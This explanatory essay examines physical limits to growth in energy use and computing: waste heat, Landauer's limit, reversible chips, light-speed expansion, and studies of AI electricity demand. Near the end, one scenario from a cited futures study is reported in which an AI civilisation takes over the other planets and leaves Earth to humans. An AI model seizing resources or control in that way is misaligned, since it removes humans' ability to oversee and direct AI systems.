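Balbi and Lingam also calculate that no civilisation on an Earth-like planet can exceed a Kardashev index of about 0.85 to 0.9, but this looks like a mistake. A civilisation with an index of 0.9 uses 1,000 terawatts, which by their own equation would warm the Earth by only 0.6°C. The 42°C threshold corresponds to an index of about 1.09. Entering sunlight into the equation in multiples of the Earth's present supply, instead of in watts per square metre, gives their lower figures.

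Solar power releases less new heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels add heat only by reflecting less than the ground they cover. With perfect panels, the added heat is at most 30% of the power they produce, so a Type I civilisation running on them would warm the Earth by a little under 2°C instead of 6°C. But solar power is also limited, even if materials don't run short first. Perfect panels covering the whole planet would supply about 173,000 terawatts and warm it by 27°C.

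On the blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated when growth in energy use would reach such limits. He started from 12 terawatts and assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. American energy use had grown faster, at 2.9% a year since 1650.

| Energy source | Years until demand exceeds it |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on all land, with panels 20% efficient | 275 |
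| The same, with perfect panels | 345 |
| Sunlight on land and sea, with perfect panels | 400 |
| All the Sun's output | 1,350 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 2,450 |

Murphy assumes that all energy from nuclear fusion would turn into heat at the Earth's surface, so fusion would not help. By the equation above, the Earth would then be 7°C warmer after 300 years and 54°C warmer after 400. Murphy calls the assumptions "deeply flawed" and expects growth to slow as population levels off. The calculation shows that growth must slow, but not when. At the past decade's growth rate of 1.4% a year, the 54°C warming would take about 650 years instead of 400.

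### Does AI bring the limits nearer?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI could shorten the time before exponential growth reaches its limits from centuries to decades. They report that AI's electricity use has grown by 12.7% a year since 2015 and by 15% a year over the last five years. AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and they expect it to use as much as all other uses combined by about 2050.

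Their own growth rates give a later date. At the start, other users consume about 66 times as much electricity as AI. If AI's use grows by 15% a year and everyone else's by 2%, the gap closes at 13% a year:

ln(66) / 0.13 ≈ 32 years

That puts the crossover in 2056. If other use grows by 2.9% a year, the recent rate for all electricity, the crossover comes in about 2059. The date would be close to 2050 only if other use stopped growing. The starting figure of 1.5% also covers all data centres, and most of their work in 2024 was not AI.

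The paper's general formula for the time to reach a limit is t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow to reach that limit. Nachtrieb and Smith put k at about 10 for the point at which waste heat boils the oceans, so energy use would reach that point in about 1,000 years at 1% growth, 333 at 3% and 67 at 15%.

The 67-year estimate is based on all energy use growing by 15% a year, starting immediately. If energy use grew that fast only in data centres, from their 2025 average of 55 gigawatts, they would take about 100 years to boil the oceans. That is still alarmingly soon, but their energy use would have to grow about four-million-fold.

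The dates depend almost entirely on assuming a constant growth rate. If AI's electricity use grew by 15% a year until 2030 and by 7.5% after that, the crossover would move from 2056 to about 2092. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of human-written text to train on, but they treat the growth rates as fixed inputs. Their simulation also ignores heat, so energy use keeps growing until the oceans' deuterium, the fuel for fusion, runs out in about 2200, even though the heat would have boiled the oceans away decades earlier.

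Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper recommends collecting solar power in space. Neither fact affects the arithmetic, which is sound for any constant growth rate, but the case for a constant 15% is weak.

### Landauer's limit

More efficient computers could put off the heat problem, and the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961 how efficient they can get. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into a single known one. The memory's entropy falls, so the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much, which requires releasing heat:

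E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Estimates of how far today's computers are from this limit range from a factor of a million (Thornton 2026, in *RENESIS*) to a factor of a billion (*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, 2025). The estimate depends on which part of the computer one measures. The energy figures in this table come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

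| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit calculation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional (CMOS) chips can become only about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. Their energy use stays well above Landauer's limit for three reasons. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times that limit to store a bit reliably, because otherwise random heat would flip the bit. Even a simple 4-bit calculation switches at least 30 transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors, which already seems to take more energy than switching them. Each of these estimates is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the 200-fold figure is rough.

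If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, chips will reach the limit of a 200-fold improvement in about 16 years, by the late 2030s. After that, further growth in computing would need a proportional increase in power, unless engineers changed how chips work.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it need not erase anything and has no minimum energy per calculation.

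Thornton explains why this matters long before chips approach Landauer's limit. An ordinary chip charges a tiny capacitor to store a 1 and dumps the charge to ground to store a 0, which wastes the energy as heat. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) identifies this discharge as the main reason why chips use so much more than the minimum. An *adiabatic* circuit raises the voltage gradually and then lets the charge flow back into the power supply. The heat from each switch is then:

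heat = (RC/t) × CV²

C is the capacitance, V the voltage, R the resistance of the path and t the time the voltage takes to rise. If t is ten times as long, the circuit wastes a tenth as much energy. But if the circuit erases a bit, the charge has no route back and the circuit loses all of the charge's energy, so the logic has to be reversible too.

Reversible circuits must run slowly to save energy. If a chip runs ten times slower, ten of them are needed to do the same work. Electricity is at most about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre, so few companies would buy ten times as many chips to save electricity. Reversible circuits also need roughly twice as many components and a more complicated power supply. Slowing them further eventually stops saving energy, because transistors leak a little current all the time.

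The start-up Vaire tested a reversible chip called Ice River in 2025. It used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is about 43% more computing per joule, roughly what AI chips gain in a year, although first prototypes are rarely good guides to what a technology can do. In *Industry perspective*, Frank, who works for Vaire, and Edwards (2025) argue that the industry will have to switch to reversible chips because its own forecasts show conventional chips improving so slowly.

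*Energy requirements of the singularity* points out that even a perfect reversible computer would produce some heat, because it would have to erase bits that had flipped by accident and clear new memory before using it.

### Why very dense computers must be small

Sandberg's essay also asks what would happen if Chaisson's energy rate density, the power per kilogram, kept rising in computers. Consider a solid ball of radius R and density ρ that uses Φ watts per kilogram. It produces heat throughout its volume but can lose heat only through its surface. In balance:

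(4/3)πR³ρΦ = 4πR²σT⁴

which gives R = 3σT⁴/(ρΦ)

This is the largest radius at which the ball stays at temperature T, and it is inversely proportional to Φ. A human brain uses about 15 watts per kilogram and is about as dense as water. At 300 kelvin the formula gives a maximum radius of 9 centimetres, slightly larger than a real brain. A computer with 100 times the power density of a brain could have a radius of no more than a millimetre. Pipes that carry heat away allow a larger ball, but its maximum radius still shrinks as Φ rises.

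Doubling Φ halves the ball's maximum radius and so cuts its volume to an eighth. The ball then uses a quarter as much power and, if it is already at Landauer's limit, does a quarter as much computing. Sandberg therefore thinks that a civilisation may not want to raise energy rate density beyond a certain point. A hotter ball can be much larger, because the maximum radius rises with the fourth power of temperature, but it has to survive the heat.

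### The speed of light

A civilisation that leaves Earth escapes the planet's heat limit, but it still can't expand faster than light. After t years it can have reached no more than a sphere of radius ct. The volume of that sphere, and with it the number of stars and the amount of matter inside, grows with the cube of time. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes cubic growth.

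Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this happens. If energy use grows at rate r and comes from stars spread evenly through space, the radius has to grow at r/3. The edge of the civilisation then moves at a speed of rX/3, where X is its radius, and it reaches the speed of light when:

X = 3c/r

At 2% growth this radius is 150 light years. A civilisation starting from today's energy use would reach it after about 2,100 years, when it would be using the output of some 56,000 Suns. From then on its growth rate would have to fall, because each doubling of the radius gives eight times the volume but takes twice as long as the one before.

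The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect its energy in 5,800 years at any growth rate. This rules out Kardashev's forecast that humanity could reach Type III in that time, and also the last line of Murphy's table.

Stored information has a similar limit. The maximum a region can hold is proportional to its mass times its radius. Mass grows with the cube of time and radius grows in proportion to time, so Sandberg finds that stored information can grow no faster than the fourth power of time, which rules out a finite-time singularity.

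### Moving industry off the Earth

Balbi and Lingam's heat limit applies to a fixed surface area, and they accept that a civilisation could get round it by producing and using energy in space. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, suggest that waste heat could even drive a civilisation to spread beyond its planet so that it can shed heat more easily.

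Moving energy use into space would reduce heating on Earth only if the activities themselves moved, because power beamed down from satellites would still end up as heat on Earth. Machines in orbit would also need large radiators, which Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* at several square kilometres for gigawatts of heat.

Space would provide a lot of room for growth, since humanity would take about 1,500 years to use all of the Sun's output if energy use grew 2% a year. But moving industry there would also take a long time, and people would have to do it before the Earth became too hot.

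### Growth without more energy

Murphy argues that because energy use must stop growing, the economy must eventually stop growing too. The conclusion about the economy doesn't follow directly. Physics limits energy use, but economic value is not a physical quantity, and output has grown faster than energy use for decades.

Still, value seems unlikely to grow forever on a fixed energy supply. For output to grow by 2% a year, each joule would have to produce seven times as much value after a century and 400 million times as much after a thousand years. Better software might achieve the sevenfold gain by getting more from each operation, but nobody has suggested what would achieve the 400-million-fold gain. Growth without more energy could therefore easily continue past any date now forecast for a singularity, but probably not for the millennia over which Kardashev extended his curve.

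### A short burst

A singularity might be over before any of these limits matters. Sandberg describes a possible local "detonation", in which small, dense machines quickly use up nearby resources. The process might then spread.

The heat balance allows this because it gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, and the oceans take decades to warm. An extra 1,200 terawatts for one year would warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by only about a third of a degree.

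Rapid industrial growth would quickly use up that room, though. Energy use would reach Sagan's Type I after only nine doublings from today's level. At 2% growth that takes three centuries, but Binder's solar-powered economy, which doubles every 16 days, would do it in less than five months. Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to an intelligence explosion, which might need little extra energy, but a much stronger one to an industrial explosion that lasts more than a few years.

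### Civilisations that stop growing

Kardashev wrote that he saw no reason why energy use should grow much more slowly in future. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, tested this by constructing ten possible versions of humanity a thousand years from now. They combined different political, economic, social and technological conditions, discarded self-contradictory ones, and worked out what people in each remaining world would need.

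| Outcome after 1,000 years | Number of scenarios | Energy use compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Stable without a collapse | 3 | 1.3 to 5 times |
| Stable after a collapse | 2 | One-twentieth to one-half |
| Repeated growth and collapse | 1 | About 3 times, before the next collapse |
| Growing by 0.12% to 0.35% a year | 3 | 3 to 33 times |
| Growing by 0.98% a year | 1 | About 17,000 times |

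In half of the scenarios, growth has stopped. In one of these, people have settled as far out as Neptune yet use only a third more energy than today, so a civilisation can spread through space without using much more power. Only the last scenario passes Type I. In it, an AI civilisation takes over the other planets and leaves the Earth to humans.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues don't claim that any scenario is more likely than another, so five out of ten scenarios does not mean a 50% probability. They also assume that everyone uses 75 gigajoules a year, close to today's average, so total energy use can grow only if the population does. By White's measure, energy per person, none of the ten civilisations advances.

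The growth rates are averages over a thousand years, so growth could be much faster over shorter periods. An AI civilisation whose energy use grew 17,000-fold in one decade and then stayed level for 990 years would have the same 0.98% average.
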